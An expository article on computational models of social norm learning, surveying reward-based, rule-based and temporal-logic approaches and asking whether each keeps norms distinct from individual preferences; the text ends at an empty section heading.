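# Computational models of norm learning and whether they treat norms as distinct from preferences

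## Norms, preferences and how machines learn either

Computational models of norm learning are computer programs that infer a community's social norms from evidence about how its members behave. The learner may be a robot, a simulated agent in a grid world, or an agent that runs on a language model. Researchers build these models partly to explain how people learn unwritten rules, and partly so that machines can follow those rules when they act among people.

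A lawn lies between a car park and an office door, and everyone walks round it, although the way across is shorter. They may dislike wet grass, or there may be a norm against crossing, so that anyone who did would get a look from a colleague or a remark from the caretaker. People take the same path in both cases, but a visitor who wants to fit in needs to know which explanation is right, because the norm would still apply on a dry day, when a dislike of wet grass would no longer be a reason to walk round.

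A preference is an individual's ranking of outcomes or actions, such as dry shoes above wet ones or a short walk above a long one. A norm is a community's standard for which behaviour is acceptable and which is not, and a group's normative system is the full set of norms it holds at one time. A sanction is any response that penalises someone for violating a norm, from a disapproving look or remark to exclusion.

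People can still do what a norm forbids, as when a visitor steps onto grass that everyone is expected to keep off. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this feature into a test in which a newcomer agent has to discover the hidden norm of a simulated community. The newcomer can always carry out the violation, and the sanction comes afterwards, so it cannot infer what the community permits from what the environment allows.

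### What is usual and what is required

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not to perform an action in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow the instruction and enough of them demand that others follow it. The second condition distinguishes norms from widespread preferences. Many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody demands it of anyone else, so the habit is a preference, whereas standing in line to order the coffee is a norm. Brushing one's teeth in the morning, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), is also a preference, because people do it whatever they expect others to do. Psychologists mark the same contrast with the terms "descriptive norm", for what most people do, and "injunctive norm", for what people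 think one ought to do.

What is usual can also differ from what is required. Malle and colleagues point out that people sometimes continue to demand a behaviour strongly while compliance declines, and that compliance can be high under weak demand if the behaviour is rewarding in itself. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported an extreme case in 1972, in which starving hunters among the Ik people went out alone so that nobody could expect them to share their prey. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have found few and missed the norm that explained why the hunters went out alone.

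Researchers disagree on whether the definition of a norm should include sanctions. Malle and colleagues leave them out because a community could hold a norm that has never needed enforcing. Li and colleagues define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. The choice matters in practice because a learner that relies on sanctions has little to learn from where nearly everyone complies. Even when sanctions occur, they may carry little information. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) note in *Reading the Room* that people often sanction by silence, avoidance or withdrawal of cooperation, none of which identifies the rule that was violated.

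The line between norm and preference is also less clear than the coffee example makes it look. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who follow a social norm have a conditional preference for following it, which holds only while they expect others to conform and believe that others think conformity is right. On this account, the people who walk round the lawn do have a preference, but unlike a dislike of wet grass, it would disappear if their colleagues began to cross and nobody minded.

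### Rewards, games and Bayes' rule

Most of the models represent preferences as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state or action. The agent tries to maximise this reward over time. For someone walking to the office, the function might give a small penalty for each step, a larger penalty for wet shoes and a positive reward for reaching the door. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) interpret the reward function in their model as representing an agent's individual desires.

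Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which an agent learns to act well from numerical rewards. The agent tries actions and shifts towards those that brought higher total rewards. Approval and disapproval can serve as rewards, so an agent could in principle learn a norm by breaking it and receiving a penalty. Malle and colleagues object that nobody would want a robot to learn what is appropriate by trial and error around people.

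Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and infers the reward function that best explains it, so the learner can watch others instead of making the mistakes itself. If people walk round the lawn, an IRL algorithm would infer that stepping on the grass carries a low reward. That inference may predict well where people will walk in future, but it doesn't explain why the reward is low.

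Norms involve other people, whom a single-agent model leaves out. In a Markov game, several agents share an environment, each with its own reward function. At each step all the agents choose an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and those actions, which is what "Markov" means. But whether an agent has kept a norm often depends on what happened earlier. For example, one norm in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulation is "pay the cleaner within thirty steps", which can't be checked by looking at a single moment. Their norms therefore classify an agent's whole history of states and actions.

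Bayes' rule tells a learner how far a piece of evidence should shift its beliefs. In symbols, for a hypothesis *h* and evidence *e*:

P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*e*)

To update the probability of a hypothesis, the learner multiplies its earlier probability by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then divides by the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose someone thinks a café is equally likely to be open or closed, and knows that its windows are dark 90% of the time when it is closed and 30% when it is open. On seeing dark windows, that person should raise the probability that it is closed from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. If the windows were equally likely to be dark in both cases, seeing them dark would change nothing. Similarly, seeing people walk round the lawn doesn't help the learner choose between the two explanations, because both predict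 it.

### From programmed norms to learned ones

Research on norms among software agents dates from about the early 1990s, and at first designers wrote the norms into the agents. Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues (2014) call this approach "offline design" in *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems*. In one early simulation, by Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi, agents searched a grid for food, gaining strength when they ate and losing it when they moved. The simulation compared agents that followed norms with agents that only calculated their own advantage, and norms lowered violence and raised average strength. The method worked in small worlds that the designers had built, but elsewhere it had two weaknesses. A designer had to add every new norm, and the method assumed that all agents in a society held the same norms, which is unrealistic where agents come and go and rival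 norms compete.

Human norms are a poor fit for such a method because they are numerous, local and changeable. An experiment in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, suggests how local they are. A hundred people looked at pictures of ordinary scenes, such as a library, a jogging path and a boardroom, and typed in what one is supposed to do, allowed to do, or not allowed to do there. Among the seven most frequent answers of each type for each scene, 95% of the actions one is supposed to perform and 84% of the permitted actions came up for one scene only. These figures probably overstate somewhat how local norms are, since a norm that holds everywhere, such as not hitting people, may not come to mind when one looks at a picture of a library. Norms also change, and Wynn and colleagues cite experiments in which they emerged or shifted within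 a single episode of repeated interaction.

By 2014 researchers had tried several ways for agents to detect norms for themselves. Some agents copied the majority. Others learned from repeated encounters with their neighbours, or searched records of past events for actions that regularly occurred with a reward or a penalty. Mahmoud and colleagues still counted norm detection among the obvious gaps in the field. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded one attempt to fill this gap, led by Bertram Malle of Brown University with colleagues there and at Tufts. According to DARPA's *Teaching Robots “Manners”* (2017), the project set out to describe norms formally, study experimentally how the human mind represents and activates them, and examine how they can be learned. It produced a representation of human norms that programmers can code into machines, and an algorithm that learns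 norms for unfamiliar situations from human data. The agency gave the example of a person whose phone rings in a quiet library, and who silences it, whispers, and goes outside before talking normally. Reza Ghanadan, the agency's programme manager, conceded that nobody yet knew how to build meaningful norm processing into a working system.

Malle and colleagues recommended combining programming with learning, so that designers supply a starting set of norms and the machine revises and extends it. Observation alone supplies too little evidence, because people who obey a prohibition usually do nothing that an observer could see, and people aren't praised for routine compliance such as standing in line.

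Language models changed the starting point for norm learning because they absorb many familiar norms from text. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal by Bastin Tony Roy Savarimuthu and colleagues to use language models for an agent's reasoning about norms, intended to overcome the rigidity of symbolic methods. To see how such models handle unfamiliar norms, Li and colleagues tested seven of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 50 invented ones. The best model completed its task without a single violation in 55.3% of test episodes.

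### Four questions and five positions

Models built since then differ in what a learner acquires when it learns a norm. Four questions about each model make these differences clear.

1. Is the norm a separate variable from preferences? A program can store one number for the grass, with the dislike and the prohibition mixed together in it, or it can store a number for the dislike and a separate entry for the rule. Only the program with two entries can drop the rule and leave the dislike as it was.

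2. Does different evidence bear on it? Malle and colleagues distinguish explicit instruction, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and approval or disapproval. On a hot beach many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, so the frequency of the two acts settles little. But standing in line costs people something that they would rather avoid, and those who push in get a scolding.

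3. Does it enter choice as a limit or as a cost? A limit takes crossing the lawn off the list of options, however late the walker is. A cost leaves crossing on the list and subtracts an amount, the violation cost, from its reward, so that a walker who is late enough will cross.

4. What keeps it in force? Fear of sanctions is the obvious answer, but people often keep to norms when nobody could catch them, and punishing others takes effort that each person would rather leave to someone else. Guilt, habit and the example of others are further candidates. Among the points that divide psychologists in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) is whether the motive to comply is intrinsic or a means to some other end.

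Researchers have modelled norms in five broad ways. Some treat a norm as part of a reward function, which a learner acquires by the same methods as any other reward. Sarathy and colleagues treat a norm as an explicit rule, such as a ban on yelling in libraries, which the learner stores with a measure of how well the evidence supports it. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model, each agent assumes that the others pursue their own desires while complying with a shared set of rules, and infers those rules from what the others do. Li and colleagues, like Wynn and colleagues, treat a norm as part of a group's shared scheme for classifying acts as punishable or not, which may include arbitrary "silly rules" as well as useful ones. In Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues' *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), norms rest on learned patterns of behaviour and sanctioning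 that people complete according to context, and preferences also arise from such patterns.

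## Norms learned as part of a reward function

An agent that treats a norm as part of its reward function needs no separate mechanism for norms. Suppose crossing a lawn takes ten steps and walking around it takes eighteen. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and stepping on the grass adds 12. The penalties total 18 for walking around and 22 for crossing, so the agent walks around. If it is late and each step carries a penalty of 2, the totals are 36 and 32, so the agent crosses. Adding up penalties would also settle a conflict between two norms, or between a norm and a dislike of wet shoes.

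The main attraction of including norms in the reward function is that a model can weigh them against goals, as people do, without a further rule about which takes priority. It is also practical, because existing methods for learning rewards apply to norms without modification. Guo, Wang and colleagues point out in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* that without these methods, developers would have to set an exact reward by hand for keeping or breaking every norm.

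### From behaviour to rewards

In standard IRL, the learner describes each state *s* by a list of features φ(*s*), such as whether the walker is on grass or has reached the door. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(*s*) = θ · φ(*s*), and the learner has to find the weights θ.

To judge a set of weights, the learner works out what someone with that reward function would do. It first computes Q(*s*, *a*), the total reward that a person can expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and acting well from then on, usually with later rewards counting for less. It then assumes that actions of higher value are more probable:

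P(*a* | *s*) = exp(β Q(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β Q(*s*, *a*′))

The sum runs over all the available actions *a*′, and β measures how consistently people choose the better action. On an ordinary day, walking round the lawn has a value of −18 and crossing it has a value of −22. The probability of walking round is 98% with β = 1 and about 60% with β = 0.1, while with β = 0 the choice is random. Because the formula allows for mistakes, seeing one careless visitor on the grass doesn't overturn everything the learner has inferred.

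The learner starts with arbitrary weights, such as zero for grass. With that weight, crossing comes out eight steps better than walking round, and the formula predicts that nearly everyone will cross. In the records, people walk round, so the learner shifts the weights to make the recorded actions more probable. It recomputes the values and repeats the adjustment until no further change helps much, by which point the weight for grass is well below zero.

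The size of the penalty is harder to infer. If nobody ever crosses, penalties of 12 and 20 explain the records almost equally well, but the late walker would cross under the first and walk round under the second. In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) restate the general result that more than one reward function can produce the same behaviour. This is awkward for the view that norms are part of a reward function, because its main attraction is that it handles trade-offs, and when people rarely break a norm, the learner has little evidence of how heavily to weigh it against other goals.

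### A reward function for each norm

Norms also depend on context. A domestic robot should respect people's privacy at the bathroom door, but the same norm doesn't apply at the kitchen door. A designer could add every relevant circumstance to the state, but the number of states grows quickly. A map of 225 squares has 225 states, but 7,200 if the state also records whether each of five guests wants service.

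Guo and colleagues therefore keep the context out of the state. Their model has one reward function for the task, R₀, and one for each norm, R₁ to R_K. A small neural network takes in the current state *s* and context *c* and gives each reward function a share *w*, with the shares adding up to 1. The agent then maximises the weighted sum

R(*s*, *c*) = Σ *w*ₖ(*s*, *c*) Rₖ(*s*)

or, in some settings, just the reward function with the largest share. The model assumes that the expert who gives the demonstrations is constantly deciding which norms have priority. The learner has to recover both the reward functions and the shares from the expert's actions. Its computing cost grows in proportion to the number of norms.

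Guo and colleagues tested the model in two simulations with computer-generated experts. In one, a robot waiter crosses a room to the kitchen during a cocktail party, while guests start to want drinks or snacks at random times. The expert goes to the nearest guest who wants something and avoids everyone when nobody does. After training on 500 demonstrations, the waiter helped about as often as the expert. Early in training it also bothered guests who wanted nothing, but later learned to avoid them.

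The other simulation has a supply car following a faster marathon runner. The car should come when the runner stops to rest at a supply point for four time steps, and stay away when the runner passes without stopping. The car eventually matched the expert's success rate at helping and seldom interrupted the runner. When Guo and colleagues tested three older IRL algorithms on a version with a single supply point, all three learned to help, but two never learned when to stay away. The older algorithms' running time also grew exponentially with the number of guests or supply points.

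The simulations show that context can select among learned rewards, but they provide less evidence about norms than the labels suggest. Whether a guest wants a drink or a runner wants a rest changes from moment to moment, and those are individual preferences. The designers also fixed the number of norms and the features in advance. The fitting procedure scores only how well the whole mixture predicts the expert's actions, so no single learned reward function has to match a norm that people would recognise.

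### Teaching by instruction and evaluation

A robot can also learn norms from people who deliberately teach it. In *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), people taught norms to a simulated robot using both instruction (telling it what to do) and evaluation (judging what it had done). Their choice between the two depended on how expert the robot seemed and how well it was learning. The paper treats a set of context-specific norms as one reward function and estimates it from both kinds of teaching with a single likelihood, the probability that the robot's policy gives to the behaviour the teacher intends.

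Hsiung and colleagues set out the formulas in a companion paper. Let π(*a* | *s*) be the probability that the robot takes action *a* in state *s*, given its current reward estimate. After an instruction, the program adjusts the reward so as to increase log π(*a* | *s*) for the action that the teacher named. After an evaluation, it uses the action that the robot actually took and multiplies the same quantity by the teacher's score *f*:

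*f* × log π(*a* | *s*)

A score of +2 shifts the robot towards the action twice as much as a score of +1, and a negative score shifts it away. An instruction works like a score of +1 for the named action, whether or not the robot took it.

In the experiment, a robot had to reach a goal colour on a grid of fifty coloured squares while avoiding prohibited colours. Computer programs acted as its teachers, giving it instruction and evaluation. More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more evaluation tended to help the robot reach the goal, although the proportions mattered only modestly. A mixture of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation gave the best compromise.

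What the robots learned depended on what their teachers evaluated. When simulated teachers scored a robot's current plan by its long-term consequences, far-sighted robots reached the goal but broke many norms, while short-sighted robots broke few norms but rarely reached the goal. Teachers who scored only the latest step, with an extra penalty for an immediate violation, trained far-sighted robots to reach the goal while breaking few norms. This fits the idea that a norm concerns the act itself more than its consequences, but results from simulated teachers can't show that people teach this way. In the main study, robots also learned faster and better when teachers could say which rooms were acceptable instead of correcting each step inside them.

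After training, the robot on the coloured grid has five reward values, one for each colour. The goal and the prohibitions differ only in the size and sign of their values, which don't show whether a colour is prohibited or merely unpleasant to walk on.

### A separate signal from stories

The norm can instead come from a different source than the task. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) used *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. They took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the two names with pronouns, and trained language models to identify which boy each sentence described. The best model correctly classified about 91% of the test sentences, which were held out of training, while human volunteers agreed with the comic 82% of the time.

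In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues then gave this classifier to agents playing text-based games. Each agent received a task reward from the game and a normative score from the classifier. Two agents multiplied the task reward by a version of the score. A third left the task reward unchanged and used the score to re-rank the available actions before choosing one, a technique called policy shaping.

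In a superhero game, the quickest way to stop a bank robbery was to beat an informant and shoot the robber, and an agent trained on task reward alone learned to do that. The two agents that multiplied the rewards almost always took the longer, peaceful route, and the policy-shaping agent usually did too.

The order changed in a post office game, where the task was to stamp forms and each act of helping a customer made one form worthless. The multiplying agents hardly ever helped. This is expected, because multiplying a kind act's zero task reward still gives zero. The policy-shaping agent helped far more often, which lowered its task score to about 40% of the highest.

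Here the norm and the task reward rest on different evidence, and a designer can change one without changing the other. But the quality of the norm signal is a problem. Al Nahian and colleagues had crowd workers describe each action in several ways, and the wording alone could change what an agent learned to do. On average, the classifier rated making fun of others as more normative than non-normative (0.324 against 0.202) and walking north as more non-normative than normative (0.310 against 0.274). It also scores helpful acts that nobody demands, so it measures something closer to good behaviour in general than to adherence to norms.

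### Shared demonstrations and individual preferences

Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, divide the work differently. Their method first applies IRL to each demonstrator separately, which gives a list of reward functions, **r**. It then shows someone pairs of behaviours and asks which is better, in order to learn how much weight, **w**, each reward function should have. The probability that this person prefers behaviour *i* to behaviour *j* is

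exp(**w** · **r**(*i*)) / [exp(**w** · **r**(*i*)) + exp(**w** · **r**(*j*))]

This applies the same IRL choice formula to whole courses of action. The program uses Bayes' rule to update the weights after each answer, and it picks pairs whose answers should narrow down the weights most.

In one test, six people were lost in a burning building and the agent's built-in task was to use a fire extinguisher. It learned from 50 demonstrations that people should be rescued, and from 25 comparisons that rescue took priority over the fire. On average, it saved 5.76 of the six people and spent 40 of its 75 time steps on the fire. A method that learned from 1,000 comparisons alone saved about as many people but spent only 12 steps on the fire. The test was uneven because the second method had neither the demonstrations nor the built-in reward.

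In another test, which bears more directly on norms and preferences, one demonstrator helped people and another cleaned floors, but both avoided stepping on vases. Peschl and colleagues then supplied comparisons that always favoured breaking more vases, but the agent broke fewer and fewer as training went on. The weights can't be negative, so the person choosing them can shift the balance between helping and cleaning but can't reverse something both demonstrators agree on.

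Here, a reward-based model comes close to treating a norm as something one individual's preferences can't override. But the protection is fragile. When the researchers added a delivery task whose reward didn't account for vases, agents broke more vases as the weight on deliveries rose. The demonstrators may also have only shared a dislike of broken vases, which the method would have treated the same way as a norm. All the demonstrations and comparisons were synthetic.

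In 2025 and 2026, researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to learn the values of particular cultural communities, and combined demonstrations with comparisons to learn several values at once. *HAVA*, by Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, combines norms written as rules with norms learned from data in one reinforcement learner by weighting the learner's rewards.

### Can the system say which part is the norm?

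Stuart Russell and colleagues suggested inverse reinforcement learning as a way to make AI systems do what people want. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, object that people also expect an agent to explain its actions. Someone standing in a queue can explain that they want a ticket, or that this is how queues work. An agent with a learned reward function can cite only the fact that standing there scores highest. It has no norm to cite, and none that people could inspect or correct when it has learned the wrong thing.

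Arnold and colleagues use shoplifting to show how an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) agent can learn the wrong thing. A trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the shopper, and a shoplifter who gets caught loses 100. Buying yields a gain of 30, so stealing has a higher expected value whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30%. An IRL agent that watches shoppers who follow these incentives will learn to steal. Arnold and colleagues accept that any method of learning morality by observation has this problem, but argue that an opaque reward function makes the mistake harder to correct, for instance by talking to the agent.

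*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) describes a norm that no ordinary reward function can capture. In essence, a machine moves back and forth between two end states through a middle one, and its norms require it to continue to the far side each time instead of turning back. The right action in the middle state therefore depends on where the machine came from. A reward function that uses only the current state, the action and the next state always has a best policy with one fixed action for the middle state, and that action is wrong half the time. Adding the previous state to the description would solve this case, but the paper argues that designers can't know which parts of the past will matter unless they already know the norm.

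Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, argue that a reward function merges other people's personal preferences with the community's norms unless it is designed to distinguish them. A hospital robot with a merged function couldn't tell that, after a patient who liked the blinds open goes home, it should stop keeping them open but continue to knock before entering.

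Defenders of the position can answer that a model does not have to reduce everything to a single number. Guo and colleagues give each norm its own reward function, Al Nahian and colleagues take the normative score from a separate classifier, and MORAL uses a separate reward function for each demonstrator.

This answers much of the objection, but in all three systems the separation comes from the designers, who fixed the number of norms, trained a classifier on conduct already labelled as proper or improper, or sorted the demonstrations by demonstrator. The learning procedure doesn't discover that a component is a norm. Once the designers have supplied that distinction, the norm is a separate variable measured in units of reward, which greatly weakens the claim that it is just another part of the reward function. Separation alone also doesn't make a norm easy to cite when the component is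 a neural network that assigns odd values to walking north.

A reward function puts norms and other goals on a common scale, and Malle and colleagues doubt that reward is the right one. The value of saving a kilowatt-hour is measurable and stable, while the value of complying with a norm is often vague and can change in a new situation. They suggest measuring everything by how strongly the community demands or prohibits it, from −1 for the firmest prohibition to +1 for the firmest requirement. Efficiency would then be one more norm, perhaps with a strength of 0.3. The robot would receive a penalty for violations but no reward for compliance, because otherwise it could collect endless rewards for all the things it isn't doing wrong.

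The critics have also moved towards reinforcement learning. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little use expert demonstrations to learn which actions are obligatory or permitted in certain states. Their agent still learns its task from rewards, but it must take any action it has learned is obligatory in its current state.

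## Norms learned as explicit rules and constraints

An explicit rule, such as "do not cross the lawn", is a statement that a program stores separately from its rewards. People can inspect and correct a norm stored this way, and the program can cite it. Arnold and colleagues found that a learned reward function lacks such a norm.

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, built a simulated shopping robot that can cite its rules. Its user wants glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one. It has a strong rule against leaving the store with anything it hasn't bought, and a weaker rule to leave with everything the user wants. It buys the glasses and leaves. If the user asks why it didn't bring both, the program constructs an alternative in which the robot takes both and pays only for the watch, checks this against the rules,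 and replies that it would have broken a more important rule. In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019), the user can also add a norm with a sentence beginning "you must", remove a norm, or ask what would happen if the norms were different.

However, the format alone doesn't distinguish norms from preferences. The ban on shoplifting is a norm and the second rule records what one user wants, but the robot stores both in the same notation and expresses both with "must". Whether an entry is a norm depends on what else the program records about it and on the evidence for it.

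### What a stored norm should contain

Under Malle and colleagues' definition, an agent complies with a norm only if it knows that the community follows and demands the behaviour, and acts for that reason. The agent therefore needs a representation of the norm. This should record an action, the context in which the norm applies, and whether the norm prescribes, prohibits or permits the action. It should also record the norm's prevalence, which is the share of people who comply, and demand, which is how strongly people insist on compliance. English terms for demand range from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and people largely agree on their order.

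In planning, a prescription gives the agent a goal, a prohibition stops it from pursuing one, and a permission confirms a goal it already has. Checking every possible plan against every prohibition would take too much computation, so Malle and colleagues suggest that the agent start from what the context prescribes and ask for clarification when a goal is not among its duties.

A robot could activate the right norms by recognizing that it is in a library and then retrieving the library's norms. Alternatively, individual features, such as someone giving a speech or another person's phone on a table, could each activate their own norms. The two methods can support each other, because a few activated norms may be enough for the robot to identify the context.

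The designer gives the agent a starting estimate of a norm's prevalence, which the agent revises by watching people and asking them. The agent estimates how strongly people demand that the norm be followed from how widely they comply, how forcefully they express the demand and how severely they respond to violations. When two norms conflict, the agent should break the one with the weaker demand. Malle and colleagues also expect people to store norms in networks, with a core of strong or widely shared norms. In their early experiments, the norms that participants mentioned first for a scene tended to be the ones that most participants mentioned.

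### Learning what is permitted where

Sarathy and colleagues put several of these requirements into a notation. A norm consists of a context, an action, an operator for obligatory (O), forbidden (F) or permissible (P), and an interval that represents the evidence. One of their examples is

F (library) [0.9, 1] yelling

This means that yelling is forbidden in the library, with strong evidence for the norm and none against it. The intervals come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a method of combining uncertain evidence that distinguishes conflicting evidence from missing evidence. The lower number is the support for the norm, and the upper number is 1 minus the support against it. An interval of [0.5, 0.5] means the evidence is evenly split and [0, 1] means there is no evidence, while a single probability of 0.5 could mean either.

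New evidence can shift both ends of the interval. Suppose the learner knows nothing about talking in libraries and gives each new answer a weight of 0.1. If someone answers that talking is permitted, the interval moves from [0, 1] to [0.1, 1]. If the next person disagrees, it becomes [0.09, 0.9]. The interval narrows as answers accumulate, and its position shows which answer is more common.

The data came from 360 people who looked at pictures of everyday scenes and judged fourteen actions for each. Earlier participants had named seven of these actions for the scene shown and seven for other scenes. Sarathy and colleagues then simulated two learners that moved from a library into a boardroom while receiving people's answers about what was permitted. One learner's location was always certain, while the other's was uncertain near the boardroom door, where the evidence it received counted towards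 both rooms.

In the survey, 42% of people considered talking permissible in the library, and everyone did in the boardroom. The first learner's intervals for talking were [0.27, 0.64] in the library and [0.62, 1] in the boardroom. It had no data on drinking in the library, so its interval for that stayed at [0, 1]. Because of its confusion about the context, the second learner arrived at a narrower interval for talking in the library, [0.57, 0.78], which excludes the survey figure. A narrow interval therefore doesn't prove that a learner has the norm right.

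The experiment shows that a learner can distinguish the norms of two places, but not that it can distinguish norms from preferences, because the survey asked participants directly what was permitted and so they drew that distinction themselves. The method can also use observed behaviour as evidence, but it then treats anyone who is quiet in a library as endorsing the norm of quiet, including someone who is quiet only because they have nobody to talk to.

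### "Always", "never" and "until"

Some norms concern the order of events, such as paying before leaving. Linear temporal logic can express them because it adds operators for time to ordinary logic: G for "always from now on", F for "at some point", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, use it to write the norms of a vacuum-cleaning robot, *r*. One of them applies to every *h*:

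G ( human(*h*) → ( ¬talk(*r*) U ¬talking(*h*) ) )

The arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". The robot must not interrupt people, which the formula expresses as a rule that always holds: if *h* is a human, the robot does not talk until *h* is not talking.

In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017), Kasenberg and Scheutz learn such formulas from behaviour by searching for short ones that explain the records well. They measure fit with a violation cost, the smallest number of time steps that must be deleted from a record for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. If the candidate is "never step on the grass" and a record has two steps on the grass, the cost is 2, ignoring the discount for later steps. If someone wandering at random would step on the grass ten times, the candidate scores 2 − 10 = −8, and lower scores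 are better. A formula that explains nothing because it is true whatever anyone does has no cost in either case, so it scores 0.

The program starts with a population of 100 formulas and repeatedly selects, recombines and mutates them for 50 generations. It keeps the formulas that no other formula beats on both fit and length, and the designer then chooses among them.

In one test, an agent kept trying to reach a good state but had only a 1% chance of success at each attempt. When the program scored formulas by the states that occurred, it found the correct formula, "always good", in two of twenty runs and settled on a formula that nothing can satisfy in the other eighteen. When it scored them by the agent's actions, it found the correct formula in all twenty. A learner that uses only outcomes may therefore miss a norm that people are trying and failing to follow.

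In a second test, the demonstrator was a vacuum robot with the rule "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". In every run, the program instead found "the room is always clean", which is shorter and, as Kasenberg and Scheutz point out, leads to identical behaviour. This ambiguity is serious for norm learning, because the first formula prescribes a way of acting and the second describes a desired result. The search was also slow, taking about nine hours on average in a world with 77 states, even though it was limited to formulas beginning with "always". Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that IRL could probably have handled both examples faster. The better argument for temporal logic is that it can express rules that depend on past events, which ordinary reward functions can't.

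Kasenberg (2018) notes in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* that the logic has no operator for obligation. A learned formula describes a pattern of behavior that someone maintains, but not whether anyone demands it.

### When rules conflict

In standard logics of obligation, if an agent has two obligations that it can't fulfil together, basic principles imply that everything is obligatory. Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid this by giving every norm a weight and letting the robot suspend norms temporarily. Each time step of suspension adds the norm's weight to a penalty, and the robot looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected total penalty.

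The vacuum robot's norms have weights of 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for preventing injury to people. Suppose someone is talking while walking towards a room with a dangerous mess. If a warning counts as an interruption, the penalty is 5 for each time step, compared with 40,000 for an injury, so the robot interrupts.

Breaking a weighted norm counts against an action, much like a penalty in a reward function. The shopping robot can also give its rules different priorities, so that no amount of success with a lower-priority rule can justify breaking a higher-priority one. An explicit rule can therefore act either as a penalty or as something close to a limit, and its format doesn't determine which.

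The weights can also be learned from observation. Kasenberg describes a procedure that adjusts the weights of a given set of norms until the best behaviour under them is as close as possible to the recorded behaviour. This is difficult for the same reason as learning the size of a penalty, because people reveal which of two norms matters more only when they have to choose between them.

### A robot that learns who owns what

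Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, worked with a physical robot that people could correct while it handled objects. The system stores general rules, permissions for particular objects, and a probability for each person's ownership of each object. A rule against throwing away other people's things looks like this:

forbid trash if ownedBy any

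If the system is 75% certain that a wallet belongs to someone, it assigns a certainty of 0.75 to the conclusion that throwing the wallet away is forbidden. It refuses to do so if this certainty exceeds a threshold the user has set.

The system learns rules from corrections. When someone forbids an action on an object, it starts with a blanket ban and adds conditions, such as "if owned" or "if red", so that the ban covers as few permitted objects as possible. When someone allows an action that a rule forbids, it adds an exception. People can also state a rule directly. If the stated rule conflicts with earlier examples, the system narrows it, since "don't touch my stuff" often leaves out a condition that the speaker takes for granted.

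A correction can also reveal who owns something. Suppose the system gives a mug a 30% chance of having an owner, and its only rule about throwing things away covers owned objects. If someone forbids it to throw the mug away, Bayes' rule raises the chance of ownership to 100%, because nothing else in the system could explain the ban. But the ban might come from a rule that the system hasn't learned. Tan and colleagues therefore have the system look for new rules if more than 10% of the permissions people have given contradict the current ones. Otherwise it keeps the rules and revises its beliefs about ownership.

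In simulation, the robot faced twenty coloured blocks. Three agents owned five each, and the other five had no owner. The hidden rules forbade throwing away any owned block, picking up the second agent's blocks and collecting red blocks. The table shows how often the learned rules correctly predicted whether an action was allowed, averaged over 100 trials.

| Knowledge of ownership | Permissions given for all blocks | Permissions given for a quarter of blocks |
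|---|---|---|
| Certain | 99.5% | 78.7% |
| Uncertain | 88.9% | 76.1% |
| No learning, everything assumed allowed | 58.3% | 58.3% |

The system sometimes predicted well without having found the right rules. When it had little or noisy information, the rules it learned often differed considerably in meaning from the real ones. In another test, the robot had to throw away all the blocks except where a rule forbade it, and learned from corrections as it went. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed.

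The physical robot, a Baxter, also learned from the reprimand "No Baxter, that's mine!" It stopped, left the speaker's other objects alone, and later refused a second person's request to throw one of them away. When that person claimed to own the object, the robot complied. It based its rules on what individuals told it and could not check whether anyone else accepted their claims. By Malle and colleagues' definition, the robot had learned individuals' demands, which may or may not have matched a community norm.

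### Inferring bans from what people forgo

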